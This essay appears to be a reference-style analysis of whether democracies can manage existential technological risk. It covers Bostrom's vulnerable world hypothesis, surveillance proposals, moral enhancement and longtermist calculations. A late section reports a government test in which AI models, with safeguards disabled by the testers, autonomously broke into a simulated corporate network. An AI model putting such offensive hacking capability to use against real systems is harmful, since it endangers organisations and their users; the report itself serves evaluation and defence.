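# Democracy, individual rights and collective action against existential technological risk

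## The question and the concepts it rests on

Some technologies may give a few people, or a single government, the power to end human civilisation. Philosophers, political theorists and, more recently, AI researchers disagree about whether a society that protects individual rights and divides its powers could control such a technology. Some argue that only mass surveillance, a strong central authority or a world government could do so in time. Critics reply that such power would also endanger humanity's future, and that governments that silence opponents also hide problems and coordinate badly.

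An invented case illustrates the conflict. A cheap method for making a deadly, contagious virus becomes public, and anyone with a kitchen, some mail-order supplies and a few free weeks can follow it. In a country of 50 million, one person in ten million would actually use it. That makes five people, any of whom could kill millions. The country's constitution allows the police to search a home only with a warrant, which a judge may grant only on evidence about that particular person. The five give no such evidence before they act, and punishing them afterwards would not save their victims. To find them in time, the police would have to watch every kitchen. Even an automatic screen that caught all five and flagged only one innocent person in a thousand would send officers to the homes of about 50,000 innocent people. There may be alternatives to this surveillance, such as a vaccine or a licence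 for the supplies, and much of the dispute is about whether they would be enough. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is a general form of this case.

### The terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Bostrom introduced the term in 2002, and the philosopher Toby Ord later defined it as a risk that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) point out in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* that both definitions also cover a lasting dystopia and a collapse from which society never recovers. The reference entry *Existential risk* on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, gives permanent global totalitarianism as an example alongside extinction. Defining the term by extinction alone would also be inadequate. Greaves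 observes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity will die out some day whatever anyone does, if only with the heat death of the universe, so the catastrophe lies in dying out early.

By this standard, a virus that killed millions would be horrific but not necessarily an existential catastrophe. Albert Einstein drew much the same distinction in an article of October 1945, preserved in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past. He guessed that an atomic war might kill two-thirds of humanity, but that enough thinking people and books would remain to start again. The definition also creates a problem for anyone who proposes tyranny as the remedy, because a world tyranny that stopped every virus and then lasted forever would itself count as an existential catastrophe. "Survival" can therefore mean bare survival or survival with a future worth having, and the two may call for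 different policies.

In a liberal democracy, citizens choose the government in free elections, and individual rights, courts and divided powers limit what it can do. An authoritarian government has neither free elections nor effective limits on the executive, but it leaves parts of private life alone. A totalitarian government also seeks to control all of social and private life. Political scientists call a government's place on the scale from democracy to autocracy its regime type, and governments move along that scale. A democracy that searched every home for one year under an emergency law would move some way from the liberal end without becoming totalitarian. An authoritarian government's success against an epidemic provides little evidence about totalitarian rule, which is rarer and requires far more control.

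A collective action problem is a situation in which each party gains by not contributing, though all would be better off if all contributed. For example, two parties, A and B, can each forgo a dangerous line of research. A party that does so loses 6 in profit or military advantage, but it also makes disaster less likely, which is worth 4 to each party. In each cell, A's result comes first.

| | B holds back | B goes ahead |
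|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 2, 2 | −2, 4 |
| **A goes ahead** | 4, −2 | 0, 0 |

If B holds back, A gets 2 by holding back too (4 + 4 − 6) and 4 by going ahead. If B goes ahead, A gets −2 by holding back and 0 by going ahead too. A therefore does better by going ahead in either case. The same is true of B, so both go ahead and get 0, when they could each have had 2 by holding back. If an authority fines anyone who goes ahead 3, going ahead yields 1 instead of 4 when the other party holds back, and −3 instead of 0 when the other party goes ahead. Holding back is then the better choice in either case. Any fine above 2 would work, because restraint costs a party 6 and brings that party only 4.

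The calculation depends on that difference. If A believed that its own research would very probably kill everyone, including A, its gain from holding back would exceed 6 and it would stop without a fine. Among parties who want to live, the problem arises when they doubt the danger or when each expects to bear only part of the harm. The five people in the virus case are ready to die. A fine or even a death sentence would not deter them, so discussion of their case soon moves to surveillance and prevention.

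### Two levels of coordination

A state can levy fines within its borders, but there is usually nobody to levy them between countries. Rousseau wrote in 1756 that people live under law with their fellow citizens but in a state of nature towards everyone else, and that by guarding against private wars they had set off national wars a thousand times worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) compares this with the earlier view of Hobbes, who wanted a sovereign over individuals but saw less reason for one over states. Hobbes thought that lawlessness among states hurts ordinary people less than lawlessness among individuals, because each state still protects its subjects' work, and that leagues between states are useful for as long as they last.

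Modern weapons weaken Hobbes's reason. Daniel Deudney, a theorist of international relations, argued in the 1990s that destructive technology was making states as vulnerable to one another as individuals are without a government. Alexander Wendt, another theorist in the field, built on this to argue that a world state is inevitable. Deudney has since called a world state impractical and prefers arrangements in which states restrain one another with no ruler above them. Their shared premise about weapons is therefore not enough to settle which institutions are needed.

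A state with total control at home could still fail at the second level. If such a state takes A's place in the table, its police can stop any subject from going ahead, but the state still gains 4 by going ahead itself while B holds back. Total control may also make cheating easier, since no newspaper, court or opposition party is there to expose a secret programme, and B, knowing this, has less reason to trust A's promises. Einstein had a similar worry in the same 1945 article. He thought that unless a world government held all military power, a socialist state might go to war more easily than a capitalist one, because it concentrated power further. However, a ruler who answers to no legislature can quickly sign a bargain that requires sacrifices, and keep to it when voters would have rejected it. Only the record of actual governments can show which effect is larger.

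In their account of AI, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen distinguish a race between states, which could hinder cooperation and discourage safety precautions, from state surveillance of citizens, which greatly increases what governments know about people and can do to them. A government could gain a great deal of power over its citizens and be no nearer to ending the race.

### Two questions

Writers on this subject often conflate whether survival would require people to give up rights with whether totalitarian rule would make coordination easier. The first question is about necessity and the second is about how well one kind of government performs, so answering yes to one does not answer the other.

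Suppose that only searches without warrants would find the five people with the virus. Survival would then require giving up a right, but an elected parliament could permit the searches for that one purpose, have judges review them and set a date for the law to lapse. A totalitarian government might do worse, because local officials who fear punishment have a reason to conceal an outbreak. In their book *Unfit for the Future*, the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu come close to this combination of restricting a right and keeping democracy. According to Law & Liberty's *Turn On, Tune In, Recycle*, a hostile review, they think that citizens will have to give up some privacy to be protected from weapons of mass destruction, and they admire authoritarian regimes' ability to get things done, but they remain more or less loyal to liberal democracy.

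Even if totalitarian governments reach agreements faster and enforce them better, that does not make totalitarianism necessary for survival. If a vaccine would contain the virus, free countries could survive with their rights intact, though they would act more slowly and quarrel more.

It also matters whether a proposal limits the rights of states or of citizens. Einstein proposed a world government to which states would surrender their armies, without asking citizens to give up their privacy. He said that the three great powers, including the Soviet Union, could each keep their internal structure. His position was not fully consistent, since he also wanted the new authority to intervene wherever a minority oppressed a majority, and he granted that a minority ruled the Soviet Union. Still, his plan shows that one can favour a single authority over all states without favouring mass surveillance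 or totalitarian rule.

### From the atomic bomb to AI

Twelve days after Hiroshima, Russell (1945) hoped in *The Bomb and Civilization* that the next world war would leave one power strong enough to keep the peace over the rest of the globe. Einstein wanted the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union to found a world government together. He said he feared its tyranny but feared another war more. The United World Federalists, founded in 1947, wanted to turn the United Nations into a federation with control over armaments. Soviet leaders saw all such plans as an attempt to impose American capitalism on the world, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their opposition put a universal federation out of reach. In the 1970s the argument shifted from bombs and the conduct of states to ecology and the habits of citizens. The American political scientist William Ophuls described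 the choice as "Leviathan or oblivion" in 1973, the economist Robert Heilbroner published *An Inquiry into the Human Prospect* in 1974, and the German-born philosopher Hans Jonas published *The Imperative of Responsibility* in 1979. Persson and Savulescu later drew on both weapons and the environment to argue that liberal democracies are not fit for modern technology. AI is the latest subject, and it is unusual because the same technology could cause a catastrophe and also provides a cheap way to watch people.

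Ophuls's Leviathan is Hobbes's sovereign, and the argument for it follows the payoff table. People who share a limited resource each gain by taking more, and a ruler with the power to punish can stop them. The alternative was to change what people want, which Ophuls called a "Herculean task" (quoted in Liberal Currents' *Liberals of the Anthropocene*) and gave up on with regret. Persson and Savulescu returned to this alternative, proposing research into drugs or genetic changes that would make people care more about distant harms. In the payoff table, this would raise the value each party sets on its own restraint. Law & Liberty objects that the proposal is circular, because people too selfish to accept sacrifices would first have to accept a treatment meant to make them accept sacrifices.

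According to Kirkus Reviews' 1974 review of *An Inquiry into the Human Prospect*, Heilbroner expected collapse unless societies adopted austerity and the authoritarian government required to enforce it. Answering his critics in The New York Review of Books that April, he held up China as the form of government that could halt population growth and transform a society. This meant giving up political and intellectual freedom, which he thought would be a very great loss for a Western intellectual like himself but a smaller one for people who had never had it. One critic, the historian L. S. Stavrianos, thought him too grudging about China and cited the glowing impressions of Western visitors, which is weak evidence about a country whose government decided what visitors saw. Robert Olson of the University of Illinois objected instead that the nationalism and leader-worship that discipline a population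 are unsuited to problems that need cooperation between countries, and that governments built around an infallible leader learn badly from their mistakes. Heilbroner offered little in reply beyond what he called his "stubborn skepticism" that free societies would respond in time. He also thought there was no hope of nations sharing wealth equitably, so even by his own reasoning strong government at home would leave the problem of collective action between nations unsolved.

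Jonas reached the widest public; *Rethinking Responsibility in a Planetary Age* puts sales of his book in Germany alone at more than 200,000. He starts from the rule that nobody may gamble with "the existence or the essence of man as a whole". Because forecasts are uncertain and the stakes unlimited, he concludes that a prediction of doom should weigh more than a prediction of bliss. He wants change "freely if possible, compelled if necessary", and goes on to wonder whether a "well-intentioned, well-informed tyranny" might manage an ecological emergency better than a liberal state, and whether rulers might have to deceive the public for its own good.

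Readers disagree about how literally to take this. *Hans Jonas’ Vision of Responsible Politics for the Technological Civilization* treats it as a defence of total governmental control. Dinneen (2014), in *Hans Jonas’s Noble ‘Heuristics of Fear’*, reads it as a warning, meant to frighten people into restraint while restraint is still voluntary. Dinneen's reading fits the phrase about freedom and compulsion, but anyone who accepts it has to explain why Jonas compared the merits of communist and liberal states at such length if he only meant to alarm. Dinneen also asks whether history offers any example of a well-informed tyranny. Jonas's own rule raises a further difficulty, because it protects the essence of humanity as well as its existence, and a tyranny that controlled and deceived everyone might well destroy that essence in order to keep humanity alive.

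### What each kind of evidence can show

Nobody has observed a civilisation destroying itself with its own technology, or a world tyranny lasting for centuries, so all the evidence is indirect. Moral and political argument can establish what a government would be justified in doing to its citizens if a threat were grave enough, and what it would owe them afterwards. Whether any actual threat is that grave is a factual question, and Jonas, for one, simply assumed the answer. Formal models, like the table above, show exactly which assumptions produce cooperation or ruin, but their results apply to the real world only as far as those assumptions hold.

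Experiments put real people into such games, usually for small sums, and surveys record which liberties people say they would give up, but people could behave differently under a threat of extinction. Comparisons between countries involve actual governments and actual deaths. But democracies and autocracies also differ in wealth, age and geography, and a closed government may falsify the figures that researchers use to judge it. Historical cases can show who knew of a danger, who kept quiet and why, which statistics can't, but they come only from a world that survived. The AI laws and treaties now on offer bear most directly on the first question, since their texts list what people and states would have to give up. A law that nobody has yet enforced provides little evidence about whether giving those things up would be enough to prevent a catastrophe.

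## The argument that survival may require far more surveillance and global authority

The virus that anyone can make in a kitchen is one example of a wider danger that Bostrom describes in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, or beneficial, and some have been grey, a mix of benefit and harm. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom attributes this to luck rather than care. People keep drawing balls and cannot put them back, because nobody can un-invent a technology once others know how it works.

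Bostrom's main illustration changes one fact of physics. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make, and only nine states have nuclear weapons today. Bostrom supposes instead that a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery were enough. Szilard could not persuade other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why, which would spread the secret. If the US government closed every physics department, some of the dismissed students would guess the reason. Foreign scientists would find the method on their own. After a few cities were destroyed, governments might confiscate glass and batteries, raid homes and execute people on the spot for possession. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario because law and order survive.

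### The hypothesis

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation has sufficiently left what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. That condition, roughly the world as it is now, has three features. First, states cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make serious crimes virtually impossible, even crimes that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes. Second, states have no reliable way to solve coordination problems with one another when their vital security interests are at stake. Third, motives vary widely. Many people and states act largely from self-interest, and a few people, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilisation even if doing so caused them great harm.

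Devastation here means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people), or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. As a share of humanity, that death toll is more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the Spanish flu, but it is well short of an existential catastrophe. Bostrom deliberately chose this lower bar because he wants to know when a disaster would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic measures, and he thinks the occasional destruction of whole regions would suffice. Fewer technologies could cause an existential catastrophe, so the case for drastic measures is weaker for anyone concerned only with that risk.

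Bostrom regards the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He mostly considers what would have to change if it were true. Humanity could stop developing technology, change what people want, police individuals far more effectively or govern states far more effectively. Stopping all invention is hardly realistic, and permanent stagnation would itself count as an existential catastrophe. Changing people's motives would have to work on almost everyone. He concludes that general protection would require both extremely effective preventive policing and strong global governance.

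In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković objects to Bostrom's urn metaphor itself. He argues that engineers build new technology from existing technology by steps they can explain, so analysts should be able to map what is possible, identify the black balls in advance and avoid drawing them. He compares the analyst to a car mechanic, who can repair a machine with thousands of parts while having only a rough idea of which groups of parts do what. But a mechanic has seen hundreds of earlier breakdowns, whereas nobody has seen a black ball. A good map would also help the apocalyptic residual. Bostrom partly agrees with Ćirković. He suggests that the balls might have textures that hint at their colour, and he recommends slowing work on technologies that already look dangerous, such as cheaper ways to enrich uranium.

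### Which dangers call for which remedy

Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability, and they do not all call for surveillance.

| Type | Example | How the disaster happens | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | "Surprising strangelets": a physics experiment converts the planet into strange matter | A technology has a hidden danger, and well-meaning people who are not in a race use it | More caution and better risk assessment |
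| 1 | "Easy nukes" | Mass destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual carries it out | Preventive policing, and global governance if some states refuse to police |
| 2a | "Safe first strike" | A few powerful actors, usually states, gain by using a weapon that can devastate civilisation | Global governance |
| 2b | "Worse global warming" | A great many people each gain by doing slight damage, and the damage adds up | Global governance, with ordinary law enforcement at home |

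Type 1 depends on how easy a weapon is to make and how much a single use destroys. Bostrom imagines that a semi-skilled team of five could make one small nuclear bomb in a year. Most cities would probably survive. If the same team could instead make a germ in that time that kills billions from a single release, one success anywhere would be enough, and he expects that civilisation would probably end within a few years.

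Miscalculation is a different danger. In 1954 American scientists predicted that the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb would yield 6 megatons, or 8 at most. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute. During the Second World War, their predecessors had calculated that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, and that calculation happened to be right. More policing would not have improved either calculation, but scientists might have spent longer checking them in a world without wartime rivalry. Bostrom therefore treats a real case of this kind as partly a coordination problem.

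Surveillance of citizens does little against dangers that come from states. By the mid-1960s each superpower could retaliate even after a surprise attack, largely because its missile submarines were hard to find. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, whichever side struck first would have suffered relatively little damage, and fear alone could have started a war. Bostrom suspects that stronger control at home could make such wars more likely, since the bloodiest wars have depended on modern states' ability to tax, conscript and spread propaganda. He puts a race to build superintelligence in the same category, if the leading developer had to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead to someone less careful.

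Limiting global warming poses less of a threat to civil liberties. Emissions build up slowly, so a state can punish polluters after they emit, and it matters little if a few escape punishment. The hard part is getting every state to adopt the rules.

Protecting against a germ that one person could use to kill billions would require surveillance, or some other nearly perfect safeguard, in every state. It would also require global authority, because a single state's refusal would leave everyone exposed. Bostrom compares a state that refused, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy, to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists. This is the hardest case for liberal democracies, because a right that one country's citizens chose would endanger foreigners who had no say in it.

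### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom sketches what preventive policing might involve and calls it the High-tech Panopticon, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could see every cell. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" round the neck, with cameras and microphones that upload encrypted video and sound. AI software classifies what the wearer's hands are doing and what objects are nearby. If something looks suspicious, the software passes the feed to a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer, ask for a better view or send a police unit or a drone. People may take the tag off only in places with enough sensors. The software blurs intimate body parts, and both software and human supervisors monitor the officers. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names deliberately, as a reminder of the other uses such a system could have.

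He suggests that if the cost fell to around $140 per person a year, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1 per cent of world output. For the 7.7 billion or so people alive in 2019, that would have cost about $1.08 trillion, or 1.2 per cent of that year's world output of roughly $88 trillion at market exchange rates. At purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries, output was roughly $135 trillion and the share was 0.8 per cent. His claim therefore holds at purchasing power parity but narrowly fails at market rates. Market rates better reflect the cost of chips and data centres, which countries buy at world prices, while purchasing power parity better reflects the wages of local officers. Output at market rates has since grown to around $120 trillion, partly through inflation, so $140 for each of some 8.2 billion people would now be just under 1 per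 cent at market rates too.

The $140 figure is an assumption, and it matters more than the choice of measure. It allows 1.6 cents for each hour of a person's life to cover the device, data, software and officers. At that price, people could review only a tiny part of the footage. In a country with an income of $1,000 per head, the system would take 14 per cent of income, so rich countries would have to pay for poor ones. Bostrom expects savings from reduced ordinary crime to cover the cost, but only if the system works as advertised.

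Preventive policing would have to stop almost every attempt. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. Among 8 billion people, one in a million is 8,000. If each of them makes one attempt a year, there are 800,000 attempts in a century. To keep the average below one success per century, the police would have to stop more than 99.999875 per cent of them.

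Even that standard is weaker than it looks. If *m* is the share of attempts that the police miss, and attempts succeed or fail independently, the chance of a century with no success is about e^(−800,000*m*). At one miss in 800,000, that chance is only 37 per cent. For a 90 per cent chance, the police could miss only about one attempt in 7.6 million. If each success destroyed one city rather than civilisation, people might accept a lower standard, but a system that stopped 99.9 per cent of attempts would still let eight cities be destroyed each year.

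These figures assume that the same 8,000 people keep trying. If the police catch them at the first attempt and hold them, only newcomers replace them. There are about 130 million births a year, so one in a million would add 130 people a year, or 13,000 over a century. That would bring the total to roughly 21,000 attempts, and the tolerable miss rate for the police would be one in 21,000. Other barriers would reduce the burden on the police further. If the difficulty of the task defeats 99 per cent of attempts, controls on materials stop 99 per cent of the rest, and the police stop 99 per cent of what remains, only one attempt in a million gets through. That meets the original standard without near-perfect policing. However, the calculation requires the three barriers to fail independently, and a chemist clever enough to get past one is more likely to get past the others.

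The police might also arrest innocent people. Bostrom thinks that after a few great cities had been destroyed, the public would probably support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. If there were 8,000 plotters, 800,000 innocent people would be imprisoned. He accepts that the system's success would depend on how long the weapon takes to make, how visible the preparations are and whether they look different from ordinary activity. For example, growing a virus in a kitchen might look much like making yoghurt on camera.

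### Building the system before the danger appears

Bostrom doubts that there would be time to act if governments waited until a black ball came into view. Suppose a laboratory publishes a result, and a week later a blogger explains how anybody could use it to cause mass destruction. Governments would then have days or perhaps hours to respond, but a reliable surveillance system would take many years to build, not counting the time needed to win political support. International agreements are slow as well. During the Cold War, both superpowers accepted that nuclear war could destroy them, and the world spent well over $10 trillion on nuclear weapons, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. Bostrom admits in a note that states did deal successfully with ozone depletion through the Montreal Protocol.

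He therefore considers building the surveillance system in advance and leaving most of it switched off. He concedes that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism" and suggests a design in which several independent bodies must consent before anyone can use it. He also thinks that building it carefully in calm times might prevent frightened governments from rushing through a worse system in a crisis.

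The timing argument creates a difficulty, because the less warning there is, the less designers can know about what the system should look for. If everyone had worn a tag before anybody thought of the glass-and-battery bomb, the tags would have recorded millions of people handling glass and batteries, and the software would not have been programmed to flag them. Engineers could perhaps update the software within hours of the discovery, so building the system early would still save years. But this would help only if a camera could distinguish making the new weapon from ordinary activity.

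Bostrom claims only a *pro tanto* reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, meaning a consideration in their favour that others may outweigh. He says its strength is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true, and he offers no overall verdict. He argues only for the power to stop acts that nearly everybody opposes and to settle disputes where failure would be devastating, which is much less than totalitarian control. But the argument does not require that power to be legitimate. He writes that, as far as the hypothesis goes, a single superpower strong enough to impose a solution on everyone else would suffice.

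Bostrom says almost nothing about the drawbacks of stronger governance because he thinks people already know them well. The economist Robin Hanson considers such a one-sided argument a poor guide to policy. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), a reply to an early version of Bostrom's paper, he argues that anyone who looks for unfamiliar benefits of governance should look as hard for unfamiliar harms. He also cites the lawyers' warning that bad cases make bad law, since it may be very hard to weigh extreme but unlikely scenarios that favour more governance against equally extreme and unlikely ones that favour less. His objection does not refute the hypothesis, but it implies that a government needs more than the hypothesis to decide what to do.

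### Whether individuals are becoming more dangerous

In *The Case for Tyranny* (2020), the philosopher Michael Huemer argues that continued progress will certainly produce a black ball, whereas Bostrom leaves open whether the urn contains one. Huemer writes as someone who until recently had seen no very strong argument against libertarianism. He first calculates that if the species lasts another million years, with 8 billion people alive at a time and lives of 80 years, 100 trillion people are still to come. A decision with a one-in-a-million chance of ending the species this century therefore carries an expected loss of 100 million lives.

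Huemer's main argument concerns three lasting features of technology. As it advances, it becomes more powerful, it requires less money, time and skill to use, and it remains "pervertable", meaning that technology able to do great good can also do great harm. A device that let an amateur design a cute, long-lived kitten would also let an amateur design a virus as contagious as Covid-19 and as deadly as AIDS. If the trend continues, a single person will eventually be able to destroy everything, cheaply and easily. Because people are diverse, at least one in 8 billion will want to, and Huemer expects the species to last about a day after that.

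He admits he chose the word "tyranny" to attract readers. He sees no interesting argument for concentration camps or for bans on criticism or private property. He instead considers constant monitoring of everyone, especially government officials, so that others can intervene when someone starts trying to destroy the world. He is not happy with this measure either, and leaves the last item on his list of solutions blank for readers to fill in.

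It is open to doubt whether small groups and individuals are becoming more destructive. Hanson had not seen a data series showing that they were doing more damage with guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes, hacking or financial crashes. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone can kill no more people than 2,000 years ago. This seems too strong, since one co-pilot killed 149 other people by crashing a Germanwings airliner in 2015, though an arsonist in a crowded ancient city might have killed as many. Hanson also quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, whose index of the lethality of weapons through history rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb. But the AK-47 rifle and nuclear weapons scored the same per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors do.

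A flat record counts against Huemer, who relies on extending a steady trend, but it cannot refute Bostrom, who expects the record to look harmless until the first black ball. Sandberg's point about support teams indicates how that record could change. A plot that needs fifty experts can go ahead only if all fifty are willing to take part, and that protection would disappear if AI could do their work.

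The best recent measurements of this come from computer hacking. On 1 December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network. AISI had spent five months building the network and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would crack it. The models began with access to the network but no login details, and had to obtain the scrambled form of an administrator's password. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the two OpenAI models in the title succeeded in every completed run, without human help and by routes that the network's designers had not planted. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared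 with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

The test conditions helped the models. AISI had disabled the safeguards meant to stop them from hacking. The network had automated protection, but no security staff were watching it, and one set of Windows defences was off because it did not work well in the simulation. By mistake, a router also let the models disguise their traffic as coming from inside the network. Help Net Security reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But the centre thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their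 own.

Prices fall quickly once a capability exists. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. On tasks that both models solved every time, Anthropic's closed model Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, although DeepSeek got less far in long simulated attacks. Developers cannot recall an open-weight model after releasing it, and users can remove its safeguards. This fits Bostrom's point that technologies cannot be un-invented. The NCSC expects open models comparable to the two Astra models during 2027.

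Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes an earlier AISI finding that the length of the hacking tasks a leading model can complete alone has been doubling in months, not years. This is close to the data series Hanson asked for, but it measures capability rather than harm. It supports Huemer's claim that expert skill is getting easier to obtain, at least in one field, but it does not show that individuals can now kill millions. Hackers can copy code for free and learn at once whether an attempt has worked, whereas someone making a biological virus needs equipment and materials and has to wait for results. AISI also did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

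### Human motives

Persson and Savulescu, in *Unfit for the Future* (2012), trace the danger to human psychology. They start from the premise that harming is easier than helping. Most adults with a car could kill several people today, but few will ever get the chance to save as many, because there are far more ways to wreck a working body or society than to improve one. Technology multiplies the harm one person can do. Morality evolved in small groups with simple tools, so people care most about relatives, neighbours and the near future, and feel little responsibility for harm that they fail to prevent or that millions of people cause together.

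The book's two main dangers are weapons of mass destruction, which match Bostrom's Type 1, and climate change, which matches Type 2b. Persson and Savulescu think that liberal democracies are especially bad at dealing with climate change. Their governments need the votes of people who would have to consume less, while many of those who would benefit live abroad or are not yet born. Persson and Savulescu therefore propose changing what people care about, which they call moral enhancement. This includes traditional moral education as well as drugs or genetic changes.

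Bostrom's discussion of motives suggests that shrinking the apocalyptic residual without eliminating it would do little against Type 1 vulnerabilities. Nobody knows how many attackers a future weapon would need to devastate civilisation, and he treats one, ten, a hundred and so on as about equally likely. Halving the residual therefore helps only if the number needed lies between its old size and its new one. A halving is only 0.3 of a power of ten, so if the uncertainty covers three to six powers of ten, the risk falls by 5 to 10 per cent, which fits the figures he gives.

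For Type 2b, he imagines an act that saves each person who does it a share of their income but devastates civilisation if half the world does it. He guesses that a saving of less than 1 per cent might tempt half of humanity. If people became altruistic enough that it took 2 per cent, any larger saving would still lead to disaster. He allows for an indirect benefit, since slightly kinder voters might support stronger institutions, and this is probably the best case for moral enhancement. A change of heart among a few leaders could also make a large difference to the danger of a first strike.

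Huemer, replying to a reader, observed that evolution and culture already push people strongly against suicide and murder, yet both still happen. A voluntary treatment would also fail to reach the people who want to destroy the world, while a compulsory one would alter people's minds, which many would find worse than having to wear a camera around the neck.

The size of the apocalyptic residual is a guess. Many violent groups want something short of universal destruction, and governments can deter or bargain with them. A group also needs skill to cause destruction on that scale. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect that sought nuclear and biological weapons, had money and trained scientists, but its attacks with germs and toxins caused no known deaths. Its 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo underground killed 13 people. Such incompetence will give less protection if software can supply the missing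 skill.

Ćirković adds that totalitarian rule may enlarge the residual by brutalising its victims, so a surveillance state could create some of the enemies it was meant to catch. His central example is Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who invites aliens to invade the Earth after Red Guards beat her father to death. The idea is plausible, but a novel is not evidence of how often such things happen. By Bostrom's reasoning about powers of ten, even doubling the residual would raise the risk only modestly.

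### Restricting materials and strengthening defences

If a weapon requires a scarce input, a government can control that input without intruding on people's homes. Controls on plutonium and enriched uranium have helped keep nuclear weapons out of private hands. For biology, Bostrom suggests that a small number of closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so nobody would need to own a synthesis machine, and that laboratories could check the backgrounds of staff who work with dangerous agents. These measures restrict a few thousand specialists and their customers rather than whole populations. For AI, the scarce input is compute. Bostrom supports such controls but calls them partial, because they do not work when the ingredients are already widely available.

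The easy nukes example assumes a weapon that requires no scarce ingredient or difficult step, but real weapons of mass destruction have so far required one or the other. Huemer doubts that this will last. He argues that as dangerous technologies multiply, governments may not be able to anticipate every way of misusing them. One of his readers, Matthew Skene, proposed making producers and sellers liable for what their customers do, so that they would have to do the checking themselves. Liability might work for ordinary crimes, but no company could pay the damages if civilisation ended.

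Defensive technology is the other main alternative. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has argued since 2023 for "d/acc", where the "d" stands for defensive and decentralised, among other things. He wants inventors to speed up technologies that make defence easier than attack and need no central authority to run them, such as better air filters, faster vaccines and more secure software. Bostrom's similar principle of differential technological development calls for slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones.

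Huemer thinks that defence generally loses, because destroying things is cheaper than protecting them. He cites the US defense secretary Robert McNamara, who told the Soviets during the Cold War that if they built a missile defence, the United States would build more missiles at lower cost. The argument is strong for missiles but weaker for infectious disease, since clean indoor air gives some protection against many airborne germs at once, including ones nobody has designed yet. Bostrom's objection is narrower and harder to answer. For some weapons, attack may keep the advantage however far technology advances, and he suspects that nuclear weapons are among them.

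The NCSC responded to the Zero Energy test by telling organisations to fix known flaws within hours, disconnect systems that do not need the internet and keep tested backups. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, as saying that the necessary tools and standards already exist and that only the urgency is new. These measures do not require anyone to watch private citizens, but they do require thousands of organisations to act within the few months before open-weight models catch up, and each organisation bears only part of the harm if it is slow. A company that is careless about hacking may lose its own data and some of its customers', whereas a country that neglected its defences against a contagious virus could infect the rest of the world.

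## When a threat to survival could justify suspending rights

Surveillance and bans can harm innocent people a great deal, while better air filters and software patches burden them very little. A government that imposes surveillance or bans therefore owes people a justification. The simplest is Huemer's calculation in *The Case for Tyranny*, which puts the expected loss from a one-in-a-million risk of extinction at 100 million lives. Almost all of these are the lives of people who would never be born. For the 8 billion people alive today, the same risk amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, less than 0.01 per cent of Huemer's total.

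A number as large as Huemer's 100 trillion future people can justify almost any restriction. Suppose a government could lower the risk of extinction by one in a billion by imprisoning 10,000 innocent people for life. The expected gain would be 100,000 lives, ten times the number imprisoned. Huemer does not defend concentration camps, but his calculation rules them out only if they would not reduce the risk of extinction. His figure is also cautious. *Longtermist Political Philosophy* (Barrett and Schmidt, 2022) reports estimates of the expected number of future people that start at the same 10¹⁴ and reach 10⁴⁵ if humanity might settle other stars or live on as digital minds. With 10⁴⁵ people at stake, a reduction in risk too small to measure would outweigh the interests of everyone now alive.

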